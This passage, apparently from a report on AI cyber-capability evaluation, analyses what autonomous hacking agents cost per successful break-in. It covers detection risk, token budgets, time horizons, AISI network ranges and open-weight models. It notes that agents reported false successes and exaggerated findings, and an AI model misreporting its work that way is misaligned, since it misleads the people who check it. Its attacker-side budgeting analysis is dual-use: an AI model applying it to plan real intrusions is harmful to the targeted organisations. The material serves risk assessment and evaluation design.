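The argument for measuring cost depends on attackers being able to fail and try again. Irregular applies it mainly to criminals with limited resources who can attack many systems and don't mind which ones they break into. Failed attempts often leave a target unchanged, and defenders have to pick out real attacks from a lot of harmless traffic. Attackers who are hard to identify may also face few consequences. Under these conditions, cost may be the main limit on their attacks.

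A failed attempt on a well-guarded system can alert the defenders, who may then repair the flaw or block the attacker. Let d be the probability that a failed attempt closes the path in this way. Each attempt succeeds with probability p, fails and closes the path with probability (1 − p)d, or fails and leaves the attacker free to try again. The chance of ever succeeding is therefore

p/(p + (1 − p)d).

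For the cryptography challenge, with p at 1.7%, a 5% risk of closing the path limits the chance of success to 26%. Without that risk, $667 bought a 95% chance. With it, no budget can buy more than 26%. The table gives the limit for other values:

| Chance that a failure closes the path | Agent succeeds in 1.7% of attempts | Agent succeeds in 4.16% | Agent succeeds in 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 81% | 99% |
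| 5% | 26% | 46% | 95% |
| 20% | 8% | 18% | 83% |

An attacker who wants a 90% chance of eventually succeeding against a target where d is 5% needs an agent that succeeds in about 31% of its attempts. A cheaper agent doesn't improve that chance unless it also succeeds more often.

Yet the same risk of detection doesn't change the cost per success for someone attacking many similar targets. With p at 1.7% and d at 5%, the attacker makes an average of about 15 attempts on each target before getting in or losing the path. This costs roughly $58 per target and succeeds 26% of the time. Dividing $58 by 0.26 again gives about $224 per success. Detection lowers the chance of breaking into each target, but it also limits how much the attacker spends on it.

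This holds only if moving to a new target is free. If preparing for each target costs m, and q is the chance of eventually breaking into it, the expected cost per success is c/p + m/q. With $100 of preparation per target, it rises from $224 to about $613. The attacker also needs a supply of targets whose defences are independent. If they all run the same software, and its maker fixes the flaw after one company notices an attack, a single failure can stop the attack from working on every target. The chance of breaking into even one of them is then limited to 26%.

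Nobody has measured d for these challenges, and it probably varies with how often and how fast the attacker tries. In three of the web challenges, agents found the flag in 30% to 60% of runs, at around $2 a run. Irregular and Wiz considered those challenges solved, partly because four or five attempts were unlikely to raise an alarm. A 95% chance of success in the cryptography challenge would take 175 attempts, and it is harder to assume those would go unnoticed if the attacker had to make them all against a live system. An attacker who can practise on a private copy of the software can fail there without alerting anyone.

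OpenAI reports how often a model succeeds on a single attempt on CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on web applications with known types of flaws. According to the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI measures this because consistency affects the cost of finding flaws and because a consistent model may escape systems that look for large numbers of attempts.

An improvement in reliability can matter more to one kind of attacker than to another. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in seven of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten. If a run costs the same with either model, the cost per success falls by a factor of 3.5, so a mass attacker would get 3.5 times as many break-ins for the same money. An attacker with a single target can keep trying only until the target blocks the attack path. If there is a 20% chance of that after each failure, the attacker's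 chance of eventually succeeding would rise from 56% to 92%. The 20% is assumed because AISI's range lacked the defensive tools that a real company might have.

Successful attempts can be noisy too. In *StealthBench* (2026), capturing a flag discreetly enough to satisfy a panel of three AI models cost about 1.2 to 1.8 times as much as capturing it by any means, depending on the attacking model. The same increase would raise the $224 for the cryptography challenge to between $269 and $403. But the panel is only a substitute for a real defender, and the increase doesn't include the targets an attacker loses through failed attempts.

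Even these adjusted costs may be irrelevant to a spy agency trying to enter one government network. Irregular accepts that being discovered can have legal or political consequences and can permanently close the way in. For such an attack, it considers a high chance of success within a few attempts more important than cost.

### What the dollar figure leaves out

Published costs go out of date as prices fall. A challenge that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year, and a defender who relied on the old figure would feel safer than they should. Irregular proposes repeating the tests regularly or publishing token counts alongside dollar costs. Token counts let readers recalculate the cost when a provider changes its prices, but evaluators would still have to repeat the tests when a new model needs fewer tokens or fails less often.

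Irregular suggests lowering the measured cost by a safety margin, in case attackers have better agents than the evaluators had. It doesn't propose a size for the margin, but the choice often makes little difference. Dividing $224 by ten gives about $22, and most criminals could afford either. The margin matters much more for an attack measured at $50,000, because many small groups couldn't afford that but could afford $5,000.

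A safety margin doesn't cover costs that the test excludes. Irregular and Wiz state that their figures leave out the cost of developing the agent, adapting it to a particular target and paying the people who supervise it. Preparation is a fixed cost, so it adds less to the cost of each success the more often the attacker succeeds. An agent that costs $50,000 to develop adds $50,000 to the cost of a single success, but only $50 to each of a thousand. An estimate for a real campaign would also have to include the operators' hours.

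These exclusions make it wrong to compare an agent's cost directly with a bug bounty, the reward a company pays for a report of a flaw. In the web tests, all nine solved challenges cost less than $10 per success, and the seven with a listed bounty had bounties of $2,000 to $27,500. But the agents were given a website known to contain a flaw, while a researcher who collects a bounty may have searched many other sites without finding one. Still, if a real break-in were worth a similar amount, attackers could afford many failed attempts.

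Defences missing from a test are harder to allow for, because they can change both the probability of success and the cost of each attempt. Irregular's solution is to build more realistic tests. FrontierCyber partly does this by leaving products' own protections in place, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of its 197 challenges. A real company's network has further obstacles. OpenAI notes that its ranges lack defenders who could interrupt an attack, and that they contain less of the clutter found in a network in daily use, which makes the best route easier to find.

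In most tests, the agent also learns at no charge whether it has succeeded, for example by capturing a flag. Irregular and Wiz found that agents without such a signal reported false successes and exaggerated minor findings, so someone has to check their claims. Suppose a person spends six minutes checking each run at $50 an hour, or $5 a run. At a success rate of 1.7%, checking adds about $294 to the cost of each success, more than the $224 spent on running the model. An attacker can avoid much of this expense if software can test the result, for example by trying a stolen password.

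## Compute: how token budgets and prices set the bill

An attacker who uses an agent chooses how many tokens to allow each attempt. A larger allowance raises both the cost of an attempt and its chance of success, which together determine the expected cost per success. Evaluators make the same choice when they set a token budget, and with a small budget they can miss an ability that anyone could use by spending a few more dollars.

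### How success grows with tokens

Until late 2025, tests with small token budgets showed most of what agents could do, because agents often lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes, and extra tokens mostly added to the bill. AISI and Irregular checked whether this was still true by running some of their private cyber tasks with much higher limits. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or rounds of action, with scaffolds that summarised long records. Older models improved somewhat with the larger limits, but recent ones improved more and could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size.

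AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. If going from 1 million to 2 million tokens adds five points, so does going from 25 million to 50 million, which takes 25 times as many extra tokens. Raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens let AISI's agents solve another 8% or so of the tasks. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as ones the models couldn't solve.

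Even these long attempts were cheap. Irregular's average cost per attempt ranged from under $1 for easier challenges to as much as $20 for most hard ones, though a few approached $100. AISI's average was about $10. Evaluators spend more than attackers because they have to repeat many tasks. Five attempts at each of 70 tasks, at $10 an attempt, cost $3,500 per model, while an attacker with one target pays for only a few attempts.

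AISI and Irregular made too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely, and they could not say how much of the gain came from their scaffolds. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, examined ten models on 71 of AISI's CTF challenges. They recorded how many tokens each attempt had used when it first succeeded, which gave them the success rate at every budget up to the limit from one set of runs. To check whether a model was still improving at the limit B, they calculated

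g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2,

where y(B) is the success rate, in percent, with B tokens. The result estimates how many percentage points a tenfold increase in tokens would add if the recent pace continued. McFadyen and colleagues treated anything below one point as nearly flat. None of the ten models had flattened out at 50 million tokens, so even scores at that limit understate what the models can do with more.

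They also divided progress between model generations into reach, efficiency and reliability. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two attempts, and a gain in reach gives a finite price to an attack that previously had none. Efficiency is the number of tokens a model writes to solve a task, which affects the cost of a successful run. Reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach, which determines how many failed runs an attacker pays for. Newer models improved in all three on the CTF challenges. On the benchmarks for mathematics, medicine, software and general knowledge, efficiency improved less consistently than reach.

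### Short runs or long ones

Cost per success is high when the budget is very small, because hardly any attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows and more attempts succeed. Eventually it rises again, because the extra tokens go mostly to agents that have already made a fatal mistake or face a problem they can't solve. AISI and Irregular found this pattern on their difficult challenges. A larger budget lowers the average cost per success as long as the additional successes cost less, on average, than the earlier ones.

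AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. AISI's average of $10 for attempts of up to 50 million tokens suggests a price of about $0.20 per million, although the true price was somewhat higher because some attempts stopped early. The table uses that price and fills in the other success rates by assuming that each doubling adds the same amount:

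| Token budget | Cost of an attempt | Success rate | Tokens per success | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 million | $0.25 | 1.3% | 93 million | $19 |
| 2 million | $0.40 | 5% | 40 million | $8 |
| 3 million | $0.60 | 8.1% | 37 million | $7 |
| 10 million | $2 | 17.5% | 57 million | $11 |
| 25 million | $5 | 24.6% | 102 million | $20 |
| 50 million | $10 | 30% | 167 million | $33 |

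Raising the budget from 2 million to 50 million tokens adds $9.60 to the cost of each attempt and 25 percentage points to the success rate, so each additional success costs about $38. When the success rate rises with the logarithm of the token budget, the cost per success is always lowest at about 2.7 times the budget at which the agent starts to succeed. In this example, the agent starts to succeed at just over 1 million tokens, so the cost per success is lowest at just under 3 million.

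The table's costs include the full token budget for every attempt. An agent that stops when it finds the flag uses fewer tokens, which would lower the cost per success from $33 to about $26 at 50 million tokens and hardly change it at 2 million. Short runs would still cost less per success.

For $10, an attacker could buy one run of 50 million tokens or 25 runs of 2 million. If each short run has an independent 5% chance of breaking the target, at least one of the 25 will succeed 72% of the time, compared with 30% for the long run. But with the same average success rates, the long run can do better if some targets are harder than others. Suppose that out of 100 targets, the agent always breaks five within 2 million tokens, needs between 2 million and 50 million for another 25, and can never break the remaining 70. Then 25 short runs at every target break only five of them, while one long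 run at each breaks 30. For the 25 targets that need longer runs, short runs have an infinite cost per success, while a long run costs at most $10.

The tasks that AISI's agents solved only after 10 million tokens suggest that some real targets are like those 25, though luck may explain a task that an agent solved only once. Attacks with many steps are especially likely to need long runs. An agent that starts over loses the passwords it has collected and its knowledge of the network. If somebody passes these on, the new run is a continuation of the old one. An attacker who doesn't know what a target requires can begin with a few short runs. Five short runs cost $2 in total, a fifth of the price of the long run that may follow.

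McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter ones on tasks outside cybersecurity. The closest to hacking was TerminalBench, in which agents do technical work through a command line. Splitting 10 million tokens among ten runs raised the average success rate from 65.7% to 72.0%. With a total of less than about 5 million tokens, the single run did better because each short run had too few tokens to make progress. Newer models gained less from splitting the tokens, and three recent ones did worse with ten short runs on a set of hard mathematics problems. If cyber tasks follow the same pattern, long runs will become a better choice as models improve.

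The cost of checking results can also make long runs cheaper per success than short ones. If a person's check again adds $5 to each run, a success costs $108 with short runs, (0.40 + 5)/0.05, and $50 with long ones, (10 + 5)/0.30. Short runs are cheaper only when software can recognise a success at almost no cost.

### What a whole network costs to break

AISI's cyber ranges require long runs, which CTF challenges often don't. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network has about 20 machines in four sections. Later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, according to TechInformed. An agent that completes 16 steps has therefore done less than half the work. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding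 past earlier projections* describes the other range, "Cooling Tower", as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten, although AISI has also reported two of ten. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

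A run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.6. Ten failed runs at that price show, at 95% confidence, that a complete attack with Opus 4.6 would cost more than about $330. A much larger budget might still have succeeded. Three of the five models that McFadyen and colleagues examined on The Last Ones were still completing more steps as they approached the limit. Of the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stalled early in the attack, and the later version of Mythos Preview had levelled off late in it.

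These attempts began with the attacker already having access to the network, so their cost leaves out the work of getting in. The two ranges also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but did not conclude that it could break into well-defended ones.

By the summer of 2026, The Last Ones had become too easy to distinguish between the best models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed it on average, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI then built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest, Zero Energy, a better-secured network whose designers planted no route for the attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at it, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2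 Astra succeeded in every run they completed.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's successful runs had a median cost of $429 and a median time of 42.6 hours, compared with $168 and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra's. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Both models cost roughly $10 to $11 per hour, so GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner. It succeeded in all 12 attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate as low as 78%. Even at that rate, failed runs would add little to its cost per success, whereas they made up over 99% of that cost in the network challenge.

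AISI had switched off the models' safeguards for the test. No security team was watching the network, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that an error in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The $168 is therefore the cost of breaking into a well-secured network that nobody is monitoring. A company with staff who respond to alarms might stop a 15-hour attack halfway through, and the attacker would then have to pay for another attempt.

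*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes two further ranges that have some automatic protection. "Doing Life" is a small company network with antivirus software on every machine. In "Doing Life Advanced", the agent has to break in from outside through a vulnerable website. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed Doing Life in three of ten attempts and Doing Life Advanced in one of ten. Claude Mythos 5 completed Doing Life in two of ten attempts and never completed Doing Life Advanced. Neither model solved Zero Energy in 12 attempts.

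Each successful Kimi run cost about $42, with a limit of 200 million tokens per attempt. If failed runs cost the same, the expected cost per success was about $140 on Doing Life and $420 on the advanced version. Failed runs tend to cost more, so the actual figures may be higher. Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate.

The consulting firm Booz Allen tested AI models on a network with defences and intrusion sensors. It gave the models no supporting software and credited them only with progress that the network's logs confirmed. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that only Claude Mythos reached the end. As the headline suggests, the ranking did not hold once cheap software was added, so inexpensive supporting software may be able to replace spending on a stronger model.

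### Falling prices and open-weight models

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that pace, the $33 success in the earlier example would cost about $2.60 after a year and 20 cents after two.

Estimates of the decline vary widely, however. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which the token price of a given level of performance fell 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level. It also cites Erol and colleagues, who found that the cost per correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and only 3.2-fold on another. At the 3.2-fold rate, the $33 success would cost about $10 after a year. These estimates come from general benchmarks, and the cost of cyberattacks may fall faster or slower. GPT-6.2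 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy was 2.6 times lower than its predecessor's, but that is only one comparison on one network.

An attacker can also afford longer attempts when token prices fall. If tokens became 13 times cheaper, the 40 cents that once bought 2 million tokens would buy 26 million. In the earlier example, this would raise the success rate of a 40-cent attempt from 5% to about 25%. Cheaper tokens therefore make more tasks feasible on a small budget, even if the model doesn't change.

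Open-weight models offer another way to save money. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two of them with closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. On 70 narrow cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it. On the ranges, GLM-5.2 got only about as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

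The open-weight models were also cheaper than the closed models they matched:

| Model | Run of 100 million tokens | Average price per million tokens | Cost per task that both models always solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 | $0.85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $0.46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $85 | $0.85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.01 | $0.28 |

DeepSeek V4-Pro was about 70 times cheaper than Opus 4.5 for a run of fixed length and 45 times cheaper for a solved task. The last column includes only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, so its figures are for work they found easy and may not apply to harder attacks. A low price per run also matters little if the agent gets stuck. DeepSeek V4-Pro made less progress on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that was not among the strongest of its time. If ten runs at $1.19 each failed,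 that would show only that a complete attack costs more than about $4.60, but an agent that can't get past a certain step would fail however much the attacker spent.

The lag is also the time defenders have before attackers can use an ability without a provider's safeguards. AISI ran into few refusals from the open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused tasks, but a few retries got around this and added very little to the bill.

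Some new open-weight models are well behind the frontier, even when the overall lag is short. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Moonshot's Kimi K3 significantly below the newest leading models. According to TechInformed, K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading American models averaged 28.5. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that K3's successor, an October model, had caught up with a closed model from June, so the lag had "broadly held". The abilities that reached open-weight models after this lag were greater than before, because closed models had improved sharply in the spring. Faisal reports that AISI expects open-weight models to reach the closed frontier of late 2026 during 2027.

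A provider's prices only roughly indicate the cost of running a model privately. A small attacker may not need a data centre, since Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on several general measures. The finding doesn't cover cyberattacks, however, and a long attack may take far longer on one card than on a provider's machines.

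### Why tokens belong beside dollars

A dollar figure combines the work an agent did with the price of that work on a particular day. In the earlier example, a success with a 50-million-token budget takes about 167 million tokens, which cost $33 at $0.20 per million and $142 at $0.85. With the token count, readers can update the cost when prices change or estimate it for an attacker who gets tokens at a discount. From the $33 alone, they can't tell whether a later figure of $10 reflects a better agent or a cheaper provider.

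Token counts alone can mislead when they come from different models, because token prices differ. DeepSeek V4-Pro could use ten times as many tokens as Opus 4.5 on a task and still cost far less. Some comparisons hold the token price constant to separate the effect of token use from that of price, as Irregular did with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The saving Irregular found came from GPT-6 Astra needing fewer tokens, but an attacker also has to know what each model's tokens cost.

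Evaluators also need to say which tokens they counted. McFadyen and colleagues counted everything the tested model read and wrote, including its private reasoning, but not the tokens used by a separate model that graded some answers. Counting only what the model writes gives a much smaller number for the same run, because an agent repeatedly rereads the record of its work. Providers often charge different prices for tokens read and tokens written, so reporting the two separately makes the cost easier to recalculate.

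Other evaluators limit attempts by turns or hours, which makes their results harder to compare. McFadyen and colleagues had to convert such limits to tokens by measuring how many their own runs had used at that point. A limit of 250 turns on one software benchmark came to about 16 million tokens, and 3.3 hours on TerminalBench to about 7.3 million. Another model could use quite different numbers of tokens within the same limits.

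How an agent learns about its limit may also affect what it spends. Anthropic ran models on ExploitBench, which tests how far they can exploit known flaws, with a budget of 300 turns. In one version, the scaffold warned the model to finish when it neared the limit and encouraged it to continue if it stopped too early. The other version had no such prompts. A published cost is hard to interpret unless the evaluators say which version they used.

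AISI asks evaluators to publish the limits they set on tokens, turns, money and time, so that readers can tell a weak model from one that ran out of budget. McFadyen and colleagues also recommend reporting success across a wide range of budgets. Results at small budgets apply to a criminal who can spend 50 cents on each of a thousand companies, while results at large budgets apply to a state agency that can spend thousands of dollars on one company.

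## Time: expert hours replaced and hours on the clock

A token bill doesn't show how much expert work an agent replaced or how long the attack took. Both are measured in hours, and people often confuse them. An agent might spend twenty minutes or two days on a job that would take an expert ten hours. The expert's ten hours determine how much the attacker saves in wages, while the agent's running time determines whether the attack finishes before a defender fixes the flaw or notices the intruder.

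### Measuring tasks in human time

The usual measure of replaced work is the time horizon, which METR developed. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. METR's version uses 228 software tasks, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). Each task has a "human time", which is how long a professional software engineer takes to complete it. GPT-4's horizon on these tasks is 4 minutes.

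Evaluators time experts on tasks of very different lengths, then run the model on the same tasks and fit a curve of its success against the logarithm of human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

The curve comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to relate a student's ability to the difficulty of a question. Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, gives its basic form:

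P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − β))).

Here θ is ability, β is difficulty, and a sets how sharply success falls as tasks get harder. METR's main idea was to use the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. If t is the human time for a task and h is the 50% horizon, the formula becomes

P(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵃ).

A model has a 50% chance of completing a task of length h. Setting P to 80% gives t = h/4^(1/a), so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon when a is 1, and a sixteenth when a is 0.5. With a at 1, a model with a 50% horizon of three hours has an 80% horizon of 45 minutes and a 95% horizon of less than ten minutes. The 80% and 95% horizons matter more to an attacker who may get only one attempt.

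Agents may not follow this curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) treats it as a convenient shape that does not explain how a model fails. On a set of mathematical problems, it compares the logistic curve with an exponential one, in which each extra hour of human work carries the same risk of a fatal mistake. The two curves ranked models in nearly the same order and gave horizons of similar size. They can still disagree widely about tasks much longer than the horizon. The table assumes a 50% horizon of three hours, a slope of 1 for the logistic curve and a price of $20 per run:

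| Human time for the task | Success, logistic | Success, exponential | Cost per success, logistic | Cost per success, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes | 80% | 84% | $25 | $24 |
| 3 hours | 50% | 50% | $40 | $40 |
| 12 hours | 20% | 6% | $100 | $320 |
| 24 hours | 11% | 0.4% | $180 | $5,120 |

Evaluators need many long tasks to find out which curve is more accurate, but these tasks are scarce because experts must spend days completing them.

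*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out that a horizon is not the time an agent can work unattended. A horizon also can't be inferred from an agent's running time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours on AISI's Zero Energy range is clock time, and an expert might have needed a day or several months for the same attack. Some news coverage compared the model's fastest run, about five hours, with the five months AISI spent on the range. Thesis9 objected that this compares passing a test with building one.

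### How fast cyber horizons have grown

Peters made an early estimate of AI time horizons in offensive security, using five collections of tasks. The shortest tasks were terminal commands that take an expert half a second, and the longest was a CTF challenge that took the fastest team 25 hours. In mid-2025 the best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes, meaning they succeeded about half the time on tasks that take an expert six minutes. That was about a tenth of METR's figure for software. The horizon had doubled about every five months.

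Peters called the work a rough research note and paid for it himself. Each model got one attempt per task and at most 25 tool calls on the CTF challenges. For most tasks Peters, a software engineer, estimated the human time with help from an AI model. For Cybench he used the time of the first team to solve each challenge. Those teams were the fastest of many and could divide the work among their members, so a typical expert working alone would probably take longer. If the human times are too short, a model's horizon will be too short, which may explain part of the gap with METR.

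The project led to the formation of Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit. Peters and a colleague, Jack Payne, planned to add tests built on real software flaws, run each model three to five times per task and pay a security expert for time estimates. Lyptus Research advertised in *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons* for professionals to supply real timings on tasks matched to their skills.

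The resulting 2026 study used 291 tasks and ten professionals, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. With 2 million tokens per task, the 50% horizon was 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Clark (2026) quotes Lyptus's finding in *Import AI 452* that the horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. The two newest models were above both trend lines.

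Better models alone can't explain the rise from six minutes to three hours. The models in the two studies are about eight months apart, and if the horizon doubled every five months, it would have grown only threefold in that time, to 18 minutes. Most of the thirtyfold difference probably comes from new tasks, better timings and larger budgets. The studies also estimated different doubling times, with Peters finding five months for models going back to 2019 and Lyptus finding 9.8 months.

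AISI uses a stricter threshold of 80% and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. On its private set of cyber tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the doubling time at roughly eight months, which was also the institute's estimate in November 2025. By February 2026, AISI had lowered its estimate to 4.7 months, counting from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. The trend is based on few models, but leaving out any one of them keeps the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

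| Estimate | Tasks and threshold | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, models from 2019 to mid-2025 | Cyber, 50% | About 5 months | 5.3-fold |
| Lyptus, models since 2019 | Cyber, 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
| Lyptus, models since 2024 | Cyber, 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber, 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, February 2026, models since late 2024 | Cyber, 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
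| METR's results as analysed by AISI, models since late 2024 | Software, 80% | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than AISI's trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. The tasks were also nearly too easy to measure the two models' abilities. The longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit.

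A model that never fails has no measurable time horizon, because its results fit a horizon of 20 hours and one of 2,000 hours equally well. AISI acknowledges that its limit of 2.5 million tokens keeps success rates artificially low. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

Later work ran into the same problem. *The Customer Is the Builder*, from October 2026, fits a trend to METR's horizons but leaves out models with a 50% horizon above 16 hours, following METR's rule. In July, AISI compared open-weight and closed models by their average success rates on 70 tasks. An average can still rank models that fail some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how much expert work they could replace.

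### Errors in the measurement

The token limit can change a model's time horizon more than months of progress do. GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus raised the limit from 2 million to 10 million tokens and reran the tasks the model had failed. If horizons double every 5.7 months, an increase that large would take about ten months. The extra tokens, at most 8 million per attempt, would cost less than $7 at the average price AISI paid for Claude Opus 4.6.

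Some of the gain may come from the second attempt itself. If a model has a 50% chance on a task and its attempts are independent, a rerun raises the chance to 75% even with the same budget. With a logistic slope of 1, this alone would move the 50% horizon from 3.1 hours to about 7.5. The effect would be smaller if failures recur for the same reason. A fairer comparison would also rerun the successes, because some of those were lucky.

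Recent models gain the most from extra tokens, so a fixed token limit may understate the growth in time horizons. The Decoder reports that Lyptus thought it was underestimating the pace of progress.

Human times are uncertain partly because many are estimates. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others. Only a few timings exist for the six longest tasks. AISI has also given different estimates for a whole attack, putting expert time for The Last Ones at 20 hours in one publication and 14 hours in another.

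Errors of this kind affect the horizon more than the doubling time. If every human time is half its true value, every horizon is also halved, but the doubling time stays the same. Even an error that affects only long tasks has a limited effect on the doubling time. If the times are correct for ten-minute tasks, but tasks listed at ten hours really take twenty, growth from one length to the other would be 120-fold instead of 60-fold, or about seven doublings instead of six. A measured doubling time of 4.7 months would then fall to 4.0.

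Long tasks in these collections also differ from long attacks. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of the multi-stage scenarios in CyScenarioBench, although Lyptus gave the same model a time horizon of about three hours. Irregular found that the model's performance fell when tasks required prolonged coordination or decisions under time pressure. A CTF challenge that takes an expert three hours may require one difficult idea, whereas three hours inside a company network may involve dozens of small, interdependent decisions.

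The number of steps completed can misstate how much expert work an AI has replaced, because some steps take far longer than others. In AISI's early tests of The Last Ones, the best run completed 22 of 32 steps (69%), which account for only about six of the estimated 14 hours of expert work (43%).

### What an expert hour is worth

Suppose a task takes a professional ten hours at $100 an hour, or $1,000. An agent costs $20 a run and succeeds half the time, so its expected cost per success is $40. If a professional spends half an hour checking each run, the cost rises to $70 per run and $140 per success, most of it for human labour. If each check takes two hours, the cost per success is $440.

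In general, let w be the hourly wage, t the expert time for the task, c the cost of a run, v the hours spent checking it and p the success rate. The agent is cheaper when

(c + wv)/p < wt.

In the example, the agent loses its advantage if each check takes more than 4.8 hours. With half-hour checks, it loses the advantage if its success rate falls below 7%.

These figures assume that each run succeeds or fails independently of the others. If the agent instead always solves half of such tasks and never solves the other half, an attacker who needs a particular task done may have to hire the professional after the first failure. Running the agent once, checking the result, and hiring the professional if it failed costs $70 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $570 on average. The agent still saves money, but far less than the $140 figure suggests.

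*Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) argues that agents give organisations expert-level security testing that they previously could not afford. It also describes the human role as supervision, which requires someone who knows the system's limits and recognises when to intervene. That person is likely to earn an expert's wage, so the comparison should include supervision hours at that rate.

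People can be cheaper than agents when a task is short or the agent follows the wrong lead. At $100 an hour, a job that takes an expert ten minutes costs $17, less than half an hour of checking an agent's work would cost. In the break-in that Irregular and Wiz investigated, the human's successful five-minute search would cost roughly $8 at the same wage, less than checking the agent's failed run.

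The saving also depends on the attacker's local wage. At $10 an hour, the ten-hour task costs $100 to do by hand. An agent with half-hour checks costs (20 + 5)/0.5 = $50 per success. The saving falls from $860 to $50, so a group with cheap skilled labour has much less reason to switch to an agent.

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra cost about the same per hour on Zero Energy, so the cost of the whole job is more informative than an hourly rate, which hides the newer model's saving. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 would pay a $100-an-hour professional for about 1.7 hours. At the $500,000 salary that Rodriguez and colleagues used, spread over a 2,000-hour year, it would pay for only 40 minutes. A professional could therefore match the agent's price only by breaking into a well-secured network in less than two hours. The comparison leaves out any human checking, but several hours of it would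 still be cheap by comparison if the break-in took an expert weeks.

### What parallel agents change

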